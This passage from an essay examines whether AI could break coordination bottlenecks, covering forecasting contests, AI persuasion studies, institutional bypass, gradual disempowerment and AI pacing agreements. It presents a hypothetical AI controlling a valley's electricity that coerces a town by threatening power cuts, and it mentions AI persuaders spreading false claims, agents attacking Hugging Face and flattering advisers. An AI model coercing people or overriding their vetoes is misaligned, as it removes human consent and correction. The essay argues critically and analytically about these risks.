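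| Promises nobody can enforce | It could monitor behaviour and design programs that others can inspect | The need for something that makes the promise binding | Courts, constitutions, reputation or tamper-proof hardware |
| Conflicting values | It could find new options and clarify the disagreement | The choice of whose wishes count, and for how much | A decision rule that the losers accept |

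## Whether AI can outdo people at persuasion and forecasting

Suppose an AI adviser could tell a mayor that the council would pass a 10% rise in the water charge by one vote, but that a 15% rise would cause street protests. If it could also persuade two doubtful councillors, the mayor could reform the utility through ordinary votes and contracts, without anyone seizing power or bypassing the council. Persuasion is one of the four routes past a bottleneck, and here it would not require changing the rules.

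Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They mean particularly teams of humans, and especially teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and they repeat both predictions in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Both could still be correct if AI beat amateurs at forecasting, or beat experts at changing opinions that require no sacrifice.

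### How much of the future anyone can know

The forecasting prediction rests on "irreducible error", the part of an outcome that no forecaster can predict because it is a matter of chance. Forecasters often measure their errors with the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If someone gives a probability *f* when the true chance is *p*, the score will average

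(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term comes from the forecaster's mistake, and the second is the irreducible error. If a council vote has a 60% chance of passing, the irreducible error is 0.24, and a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.25. A perfect forecaster, who would say 60%, would do only 0.01 better. If trained people are already this close to the limit, a superintelligence can forecast only slightly better than they do.

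But the 60% depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who had talked to the one undecided councillor might be able to say 95% or 5%, and the irreducible error would then fall below 0.05. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the limit isn't fixed, since better polls make better forecasts possible. An AI system that could interview every voter might therefore lower the limit as well as get closer to it.

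In posts that Noahpinion quotes, François Chollet conjectures that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Roughly, a mind turns information into something useful, and once it wastes almost none of that information, it can't improve much. Chollet grants that clever individuals haven't quite reached this bound and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

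Scott Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nobody needed to forecast as accurately as possible. He argued that it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at the limit. They answer that they never meant a biological limit, and that a savanna-dweller brought to the present couldn't predict an election. In their view, people owe their abilities to training, data and tools, including AI, so better AI will often improve human performance too. They also think forecasting needs much less computation than chess, so a trained team with simple tools can make forecasts almost as good as the evidence allows.

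This addresses the savanna point, but it could make the prediction impossible to test. If the human team may consult the best AI forecaster, the team can copy the AI's answer and never fall far behind. A fair test has to limit the team to simple tools, as the original wording suggests.

In the comments under the AI Futures Project's reply, one writer suggested that if ability had a real ceiling, the best performers would clump together just below it. The writer argued that in mathematics and physics, larger groups have better top performers, all the way up to Einstein. A reader answered that the great thinkers from Aristotle to Einstein do look clumped, even though the world's population grew enormously over that time.

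Forecasting skill can be measured by scoring past predictions. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters, people with exceptional records, could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. Most people are therefore well below any limit on forecasting accuracy, and only the best could be near it.

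### Bots against professional forecasters

In February, the online forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters ("Pros") by mid-2027. Its contests come closest to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because they put a team of ten Pros against a team of the ten best AI bots.

In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of them, and the bots couldn't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus chose the bot team based on how its members did on the other questions. It then combined each team's forecasts and compared the two. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season so far. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

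| Season | Bot team's average score per question against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The Pros were clearly ahead in the first half of 2025. They still scored higher in both 2026 contests, but the difference could easily have been luck. The best Pros also remain hard to beat. Four of the ten outscored every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

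The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to beginners as well as experts. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won one of its seasons for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

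The Cup is a weaker test than the contests with the Pros because, as the Hindustan Times notes, the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. It also rewards whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, which probably favours a program that can update its forecasts constantly. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls such results more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head competitions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives more weight to profits, and mentions a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. But he won that money from other bettors, not from a trained team, and people whose bots went broke have less reason to talk about it.

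A third comparison is with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. For the first time, one system ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had objected to earlier claims of parity, noting that the best AI had a Brier score of 0.059 on market and platform questions, compared with 0.039 for superforecasters (lower is better). Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and its figures predate the July result.

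By December 2026, nobody had shown AI meaningfully beating a trained team, so the prediction still held. But it had come much closer to failing, because the bots had closed a gap of about 20 points in roughly a year. We should expect a tie whether both teams have reached the ceiling on forecasting accuracy or the bots are in the process of overtaking the Pros. If the bots draw clearly ahead in the next few seasons, the Pros were not at the ceiling. Several years of ties, while AI kept improving at other things, would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

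### The forecasts a mayor would need

AI forecasts matter even if they are only as accurate as human ones, because they are so cheap. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Some customers already buy political forecasts. Mantic, another forecasting company, supplies a large American firm with likely regulatory developments in its sector, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

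However, tournament questions are mostly about what will happen, while a mayor wants to know what will happen if she raises the water charge. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts Scott Alexander talked to expected AI to improve gradually, but thought it was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters.

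An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead. Perhaps cities mostly raise water charges when their finances are collapsing, and people protest about the collapse. A forecaster could then correctly say that protests are more likely in cities that raise charges, even though the increases don't cause the protests. A mayor deciding whether to raise charges needs to know what difference her decision would make. She can't check that by waiting to see what happens, because she will never see what would have happened if she had decided differently.

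Another difficulty is that the Cup's questions cover about four months, whereas reforming a utility can take ten years. A forecaster at Mantic thinks human judgement is still better than AI at forecasting over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

### Debate champions and canvassers

The evidence on persuasion is more one-sided. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. The table compares their change in agreement with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

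| Human persuaders | Average change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, had a good chance to win. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching helped only a little, if at all.

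Speed seems to explain the AI's lead over the coached debaters. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead disappeared.

This fits Chollet's conjecture quite well, since the AI did no better than a coached debater when words were limited. It fits less well with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that few tasks are like chess, where speed gives AI a decisive advantage, because written persuasion now looks like one of those few.

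The AI's speed let it make about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when it had to write like a person. The number of claims predicted how much people changed their minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

In the fourth experiment, AI competed with canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. People could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

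Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, people who had talked to the AI about the charity gave no more from a new bonus than others did.

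### Acting against one's own interest

None of these experiments tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests. A person who decides after a chat that she supports a policy gives up nothing, and someone who donates 50 pence of a bonus loses very little and may be glad to have helped.

Their prediction is also ambiguous. A fraud victim who puts her savings into a fake investment acts against her own interest, but she believes it will make her rich. If this counts, the prediction looks vulnerable, since people were so bad at spotting the AI's false claims. The prediction is much safer if it covers only people who understand what they will lose. Researchers could test this narrower version by giving volunteers £50 and letting an AI try to talk them into a choice they had already agreed would leave them worse off, though an ethics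 committee would probably keep the sums small.

Experiments show that AI can change opponents' minds. Of the people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% of those who talked to human persuaders. But those people were opposing a proposal in a survey, while the contractor who lives on emergency repairs knows how much income the new water main would cost him. After talking to an AI, he could agree that the main would be good for the city and still vote against it.

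The mayor might do better to leave him alone and persuade the voters who elect the council. A change of 1.9 points on a scale of agreement could matter in a close election, though it is not the same as 1.9% of the vote. A campaign could also reach people in the last few days, when the effect is largest. Its main problem would be getting voters to talk to the AI. Half of the policy conversations lasted longer than 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part. If 2% of a city's 500,000 voters agreed to a similar chat without pay, the AI would reach only 10,000 of them.

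The persuaders were also strangers who could only type. A councillor may listen more to an old friend or the leader of her party, and nobody has shown that AI would persuade her better than either of them could in a private, face-to-face conversation.

### When every side has a persuader

The contractor can use the same AI as the mayor. Each system would then argue for one side, whereas a mediator looks for a statement that both sides can accept. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each person only one persuader at a time, so they didn't test what happens when two compete. If both were equally good and reached the same people, voters might end up with roughly the views they started with.

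An honest campaign could have an advantage, because it could use AI to point out the other side's false claims. This is plausible but untested, and it would require voters to read both sides. Many would see only the side that reached them first.

Money could then decide the result. The contractor stands to lose his whole income, while each household would gain a little from better pipes, so he may be willing to pay for more conversations than all the households together. But a residents' association that could never afford canvassers could afford some AI. Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion could help small groups compete, or could strengthen the organisations that already spend most on influencing people.

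If both sides of a dispute believe the same forecast, it can lead them to settle early, but having equally good persuaders gives neither side a reason to stop.

Equal access would also leave the companies that build the models with a great deal of influence, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. If the most persuasive model wrote messages in favour of lower water charges but not higher ones, its developer could sway a city's vote on the charges without knowing that the vote was taking place.

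## Acting without an institution, and who has the authority to do so

People who can't persuade an institution to change can get what they need elsewhere. New technology has helped people bypass banks in Kenya, taxi licensing in New York and the electricity grid in Pakistan. Many people gained in all three places, but the costs fell on very different groups.

### Mobile money in Kenya

In 2006, only 19% of Kenya's 35 million people had bank accounts, and the country had 1.5 bank branches for every 100,000 people. These figures come from the Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), a case study prepared with Kenya's central bank. Banks had little reason to open more branches, because poor customers brought in little money. But for every Kenyan with access to a bank account, at least two others had access to a mobile phone.

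In March 2007 the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, which lets people send money by phone. A worker in Nairobi gives cash to a local agent, who credits her phone with the same amount. She sends the credit to her mother's phone, and an agent in the village pays her mother in cash. Within three years M-Pesa had more than 9.5 million customers, in a country with 8.4 million bank accounts, according to CGAP, an organisation that promotes financial services for the poor.

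Safaricom bypassed the banks' branches, but it asked the central bank for permission seven months before the launch. The central bank's lawyers decided that M-Pesa would not count as banking, because Safaricom would pay no interest and would keep customers' money in a trust account, which Safaricom could not lend or spend. The central bank had no clear power over such a service, so it sent Safaricom a "letter of no objection" with conditions, such as safeguards against fraud. Kenya's parliament did not pass a law on payment systems until 2011.

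M-Pesa still needed the banks. A bank held the trust account, and agents went to bank branches when they ran out of cash, which made some remote branches more expensive to run. The banks complained that Safaricom was doing banking business without a licence, and in December 2008 the finance minister asked for an audit. But M-Pesa reached five million customers in less than two years, more than all the banks combined, so closing it would have been very unpopular.

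*M-Pesa* (Ndung'u, 2017) describes how the mobile money service grew into a platform for other financial services. Ndung'u has an interest in the story as a former governor of the central bank, but the change he reports is large. The share of Kenyans with access to formal financial services rose from 26.7% in 2006 to over 75% in 2016. The main losers were bus companies and the post office, which lost nearly all of their business carrying money between towns. People who already had bank accounts kept them.

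M-Pesa met little opposition partly because it provided a service that poor people lacked. The banks had not blocked others from serving them, and the regulator wanted someone to do it.

### Ride-hailing in New York

A New York taxi needs a medallion, a metal plate that serves as its licence, to pick up passengers who hail it in the street. There are only 13,587 medallions. According to Gothamist, a local news site, the price of one peaked at more than $1.2 million in 2014 and then fell to about $100,000 after Uber and similar companies arrived.

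Those companies didn't need medallions, because the city treated a car ordered through an app much like one booked by telephone. As with M-Pesa, a gap in a legal definition allowed the new service to operate. But the city had sold medallions itself. New York Focus, another local news site, accuses the city of profiting from a bubble in their price and then letting app companies flood the streets. Medallion owners sued, claiming among other things that government had taken their property without compensation. Those claims failed, according to *Distressed Drivers*, a law journal article.

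A medallion was valuable largely because it kept competitors out, so passengers gained when it stopped doing so. But the people who lost were often drivers who had borrowed heavily to buy one at the inflated price. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Stringer Announces Support for New York Taxi Workers Alliance Proposal* blames predatory lenders for raising prices before the apps arrived, so ride-hailing did not cause all the damage. Eight drivers killed themselves in 2018, and many had cited their debts.

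Drivers won debt relief in 2022 after protests that included a hunger strike. PBS reported that the deal covered 3,000 drivers who owed $550,000 on average and cut each debt to at most $200,000, with a guarantee from the city. The City of New York later counted $350 million in relief for nearly 1,800 owners, or almost $200,000 each. New York Focus' *‘I Don’t See No Future’* (2024) reported that hundreds of others were still waiting for relief that September.

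The city still sets yellow cab fares and has raised them only once in 14 years. Khalifeh (2026), in *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty*, reports that yellow cab drivers take home $40,000 to $58,000 a year before taxes and that their costs have risen about 16% since 2022. Driving for an app pays no better on average. App drivers who lease their cars make less than $50,000, according to Infobae's *Nueva York evalúa aumentar la tarifa de los taxis amarillos* (2026).

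The city could have reformed the system by issuing more medallions and compensating the owners, but that would have required bargaining over who pays whom before anything changed. Ride-hailing companies entered the market without that bargaining, and the drivers had to fight for compensation afterwards, when many were already ruined.

### Rooftop solar in Pakistan

Pakistan's government kept raising the price of grid electricity to support heavily indebted distribution companies, while the price of solar panels fell from around $0.35 per watt in 2017 to $0.15. TaiyangNews' *Pakistan* explains that the government also helped people switch to solar by exempting panels from import duty and allowing "net metering", in which owners sell surplus electricity to the grid at the same price they pay for grid electricity.

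Pakistanis have installed about 33 gigawatts of solar panels, more than peak grid demand in the 2024 financial year, according to Dawn's *Democratising energy*. This comparison somewhat overstates the panels' contribution, since they reach their rated output only in strong sun. More than half of this capacity is outside the net-metering scheme. The Energy for Growth Hub's *Pakistan Distributed Solar* (2025) warns that energy planners have neglected most of the new panels, and reports that grid demand fell by 3% in 2024 although the economy grew by 2.4%. Farms cut their electricity demand by 34.3% that year as they turned to solar pumps, according to the World Resources Institute.

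Most households with panels still need the grid at night. The grid also has maintenance costs that do not fall when people buy less electricity. Suppose these are $100 million a year. If customers buy a billion units, each unit must bring in 10 cents to cover them. If panels replace a fifth of these sales, each remaining unit must bring in 12.5 cents, which gives more people a reason to buy panels. Those who can't afford panels, or have no roof to put them on, pay the higher price.

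This problem is severe in Pakistan because the state promised to pay many power plants whether or not they generate electricity. The Payne Institute's *Pakistan's Solar Surge* cites a government projection that solar users will shift about 545 billion rupees of costs onto others by 2034.

In February 2026 the regulator cut the price paid to households for surplus solar electricity from about 25.9 rupees a unit to about 11, and shortened the standard contract from seven years to five, the news site Nukta reported. Households had avoided much of their electricity bill, but the regulator still had authority over the grid they used. The cut may backfire, because it makes storing electricity in a battery more attractive than selling it to the grid, and the regulator can't set the price of electricity stored at home.

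### What people can buy separately

Some goods and services are separable, meaning one person can have them while others go without. A Kenyan could use M-Pesa while her neighbour kept his money in a tin, and a family in Karachi could buy solar panels without asking the rest of the street. But some decisions work only if they bind people who disagree with them.

| Field | What people can buy separately | What still binds everyone |
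|---|---|---|
| Money | A transfer by phone | Taxes, and the law that protects customers' deposits |
| Transport | A ride | Traffic rules, and limits on the number of cars |
| Electricity | Solar panels | The decision about who pays for idle power plants |
| Disputes | An arbitrator whom both sides accept | A judgment against someone who refuses to take part |
| Migration | Help with a visa application | The decision about who may cross the border |

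AI could make many more expert services available for each household to buy separately, but it can't do the same for taxes. If each household could choose its own tax rate, most would choose a very low one, and there would be too little money to pay for roads.

People who leave an institution can also make it harder to reform. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers who would have complained most loudly had switched, and the state covered the railways' losses. Similarly, the families in Pakistan who can afford solar panels are probably among those politicians listen to most, and they now have less reason to demand a better grid.

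Bypassing an institution can also lead to reform. M-Pesa's success, for example, gave Kenya's parliament a reason to write the missing law. But somebody with authority still has to carry out the reform.

### Overriding a veto

When a binding decision needs the consent of someone who refuses, a powerful enough AI system could impose it. In the version of the river example with one town at the spring, that town refuses to clean up because only the towns downstream would benefit. Suppose an AI system that controls the valley's electricity threatens to cut off the town's power until it builds its plant. The town gives in, and the river becomes clean.

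But the system can now make the same threat about anything. It could order the upper town to close its school or give up its land, and the town would be just as unable to refuse. The AI, or the people who control it, would still have this power after the clean-up was finished. A singleton would have it over the whole world.

The upper town's veto also gave the lower towns a reason to pay that town a little more than its plant would cost, which would have left everyone better off. Without the veto, the lower towns can have a clean river without paying the upper town anything.

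New York's expressways are a real comparison. According to Robert Caro's *The Power Broker* (1974), the official Robert Moses evicted about 1,500 families from one mile of the Bronx in the 1950s to build an expressway, although a nearby route would have spared nearly all of their homes. Those families had no veto, but when Moses wanted another expressway across Lower Manhattan, opponents won over a city board that could block it, and the city eventually dropped the plan.

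Vetoes of this kind also stop cities from building things they badly need. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). The more people who must agree to a decision, the less likely it is to harm someone against their will, but the more time and effort it takes to reach. A superintelligence could reduce that time and effort by finding agreements faster, which would be a reason to keep more vetoes.

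The veto of a contractor who makes his living from emergency repairs protects little except his income. It would be reasonable to remove that veto and keep the one that saved Lower Manhattan. But somebody has to decide which vetoes deserve protection, and a system that can override them all would be making that decision too.

### What would make the result legitimate

Philosophers disagree about what gives anyone a right to be obeyed. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is justified when following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgement would. On this view, a superintelligence that really knew best would have a strong claim to authority. Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

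David Estlund objects in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being right about what people should do does not make someone their boss. The upper town could accept every figure in the AI's plan and still ask who gave the AI the right to impose it. Estlund's seems the better account of politics, where people often want a say even in decisions someone else would make more competently.

Governments already override vetoes in ways that many people accept. When a state forces a farmer to sell a field for a public project, a law usually has to permit it, the farmer can challenge the sale in court, and the state has to pay. Voters can later remove the politicians responsible. An AI system could have similar authority if the people entitled to grant it did so for a stated purpose, those who lost could appeal to someone else, and people could take the power back. A superintelligence could probably explain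 its decisions and calculate fair compensation better than any ministry, but it is much less certain that people could take the power back.

Supporters of an override can answer that present institutions don't meet such a high standard either. David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to their government by staying in the country. He compared it to saying that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, when he can leave only by jumping into the sea. Governments also make decisions that affect foreigners, children and future generations, none of whom can vote.

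The World Health Organization attributes 1.4 million deaths in 2019 to unsafe water, sanitation and hygiene. The people who died never agreed to the vetoes that kept clean water from them, so whoever left those vetoes in place also imposed a decision on them.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI system would need everybody's consent, and it gives a reason to override some vetoes in an emergency. It doesn't justify a general power to override, because people can sometimes correct bad institutions by voting, striking or refusing to obey, and such a power might take away all three options.

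### If institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose those means of correction even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. According to the paper, institutions serve people both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people's work. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

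A state needs workers to pay taxes, soldiers to defend it and officials to carry out its orders. This gives it reasons to educate people and keep them fairly content. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders they find monstrous. If AI did all this work, elections might continue, but a government would risk much less by ignoring its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. These states can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and their citizens take less part in politics. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who vote but mostly don't work. These examples suggest that established political rights can survive without the incentive, though Norway and the other countries still need most of their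 citizens to work.

Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company or an army that keeps people in charge may lose to one that lets faster machines decide. Remedies in one area can also cause trouble in another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions and giving people AI delegates to represent them. They regard limits on AI as stopgaps, because the more a limit disadvantages those who follow it, the stronger their incentive to evade it. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

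The main reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online, argues that a few people ending up with power is more likely than everyone losing it. Wages might disappear, but people would still own the companies and machines, and governments could tax what AI systems earned. Only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems were honest and served them well, the systems would warn them that they were losing control, and a group that small could probably agree to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad if the AI were more competent and better motivated than people.

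The argument is fairly convincing about the people at the top, but it gives everyone else little reassurance. The notes accept that states could lose their reason to serve ordinary citizens, so the main disagreement is whether rulers would lose power too. Even the rulers' safety depends on their wanting honest advice, and the notes themselves describe a possible future in which people choose AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger.

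Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that such scenarios describe a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition, whereas people have often resisted technologies or changed their course. He expects the mere prospect of very advanced AI to provoke conflict, perhaps before the AI arrives.

The protests by New York's taxi drivers support his view to some extent, since they won the drivers hundreds of millions of dollars. But the drivers were protesting against a city run by people who had to face voters. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could help a state predict unrest and stop it early, so resistance has a better chance while the police and the officials who command them are still human.

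## Whether coordination has to come before superintelligence

A mayor whose council blocks a new waterworks can wait for a superintelligent adviser. But if the companies racing to build superintelligence need an agreement to slow down before they can build it safely, they will have to reach that agreement without its help.

Suppose the leading company needs 12 months of safety work before it can train a superintelligence at an acceptable risk. Its closest domestic rival is three months behind and its closest foreign rival is nine months behind. On its own, the company can spend three months on safety before the domestic rival catches up. If all the domestic companies agree to wait, they have nine months. To get the remaining three months, their government needs an agreement with a foreign state.

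If safety is easy, the problem disappears, because a company that needed only two months for it could take them without anyone else's agreement. Genewein and colleagues assume that developers will make AI safe enough so that the paper can concentrate on the technology, but they warn that this is "by no means a given". They leave open for research how to slow AI deliberately, for example by taxing or prohibiting it.

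### How long it is worth waiting

An agreement to slow down is worth having only if the delay does more good than harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He considers only people alive today, nearly all of whom will die within a century if medicine doesn't improve dramatically.

In his simplest model, people have about 40 years left on average, and a superintelligence that turned out well would raise this to about 1,400. A 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, so building the superintelligence would raise life expectancy even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone.

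Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. In his more complicated models, safety improves over time and extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. In many of these models, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that an overall judgement about the best timing would have to include important factors that the paper leaves out.

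His plan depends heavily on coordination, because the pause comes just when several companies are close to superintelligence. A company that pauses alone may lose its place to the next one.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing ahead, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Some online readers objected that Bostrom offers a false choice between a superintelligence that can fix medicine and government and a world that has no hope of becoming wiser or better coordinated. They think people could get large benefits from more limited AI, and that each gain in wisdom would make a reckless gamble less likely. One of them conceded that it might take a superintelligence to deal with some dangers, such as the spread of destructive weapons.

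This objection hardly affects the 97% figure. If limited AI raised life expectancy from 40 to 100 years, the acceptable risk in the simplest model would still be about 93%. The objection matters much more for the timing. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a year's delay saves more people than it loses as long as it cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. If the world were getting wiser, delay might cut the risk by that much each year for many years.

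### Whether weaker systems can close the gap

Limited AI could help rivals agree, for instance by checking that nobody is secretly training a forbidden model. It could also do some of the safety research, so that an agreement wouldn't have to last as long. But it also speeds up the race. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

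The table applies a doubling to the example of the leading company.

| What AI makes twice as fast | Safety work still needed | Domestic rival catches up in | Foreign rival catches up in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| Safety research only | 6 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| Rivals' progress only | 12 months | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Both | 6 months | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |

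If AI doubles the speed of both safety research and the race, the domestic companies are still short of time by the same proportion. They can manage without the foreign state's cooperation only if AI speeds up safety research more than it speeds up the race.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that the main obstacles to alignment research are structural and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. This is a reason to doubt the ambitious version of AI developers' proposal to have AI systems do the research. That version assumes that a shortage of intelligence is the main obstacle, so the research will speed up as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. Some forecasters have therefore predicted a critical period of 6 to 12 months in which most alignment work will happen.

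This applies the magic objection to the AI companies. A company presumably needs people who can judge whether a result is sound, and someone with the authority to stop a profitable training run if it isn't. It can't count on putting these people in place in six months just because its model has become smarter.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, gives the ambitious plan some support. AI systems worked on ten known kinds of model misbehavior, each measurable by a benchmark or an automated audit. The comparison group was 28 people, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on the failure in question. According to the paper, researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and resources. The paper also leaves open whether the improvements would survive much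 further training, and whether they damaged abilities other than mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. An AI researcher with an automated score can see at once whether an idea worked, so more intelligence and more attempts should both help. The Anthropic paper says its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, where a company would rely most on people's judgement about what to measure.

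*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that AIs doing alignment research could produce convincing evidence that a dangerous system is safe, even if they had no wish to deceive anyone. One reason is that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If three independent reviewers each miss an error 10% of the time, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases, but three copies that overlook exactly the same errors will all miss it once in ten. The volume of AI-written research would also make these errors harder for people to find.

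### Attempts to slow down in 2026

Researchers worked out how rival developers might pause together before anyone seriously tried it. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) proposed that a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities should stop the related work and notify the others, who would stop too. No such agreement was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight.

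Also in July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement was not binding, and it neither requested nor promised a pause. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (Business Standard, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*). Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

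On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic only to the first step. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

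The pledges had no legal force, and a binding agreement between the companies might have been illegal. Holland & Knight explain that American competition law could treat such an agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection, so the companies would probably need the government's involvement or a new exemption. The companies were in a similar position to the four honest towns divided by a border, which were willing to clean up but had nobody with the authority to arrange it.

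In the White House accord of 29 September, six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord was voluntary, and no court could enforce it. These measures might make a company more careful, but they don't oblige it to wait for anyone else.

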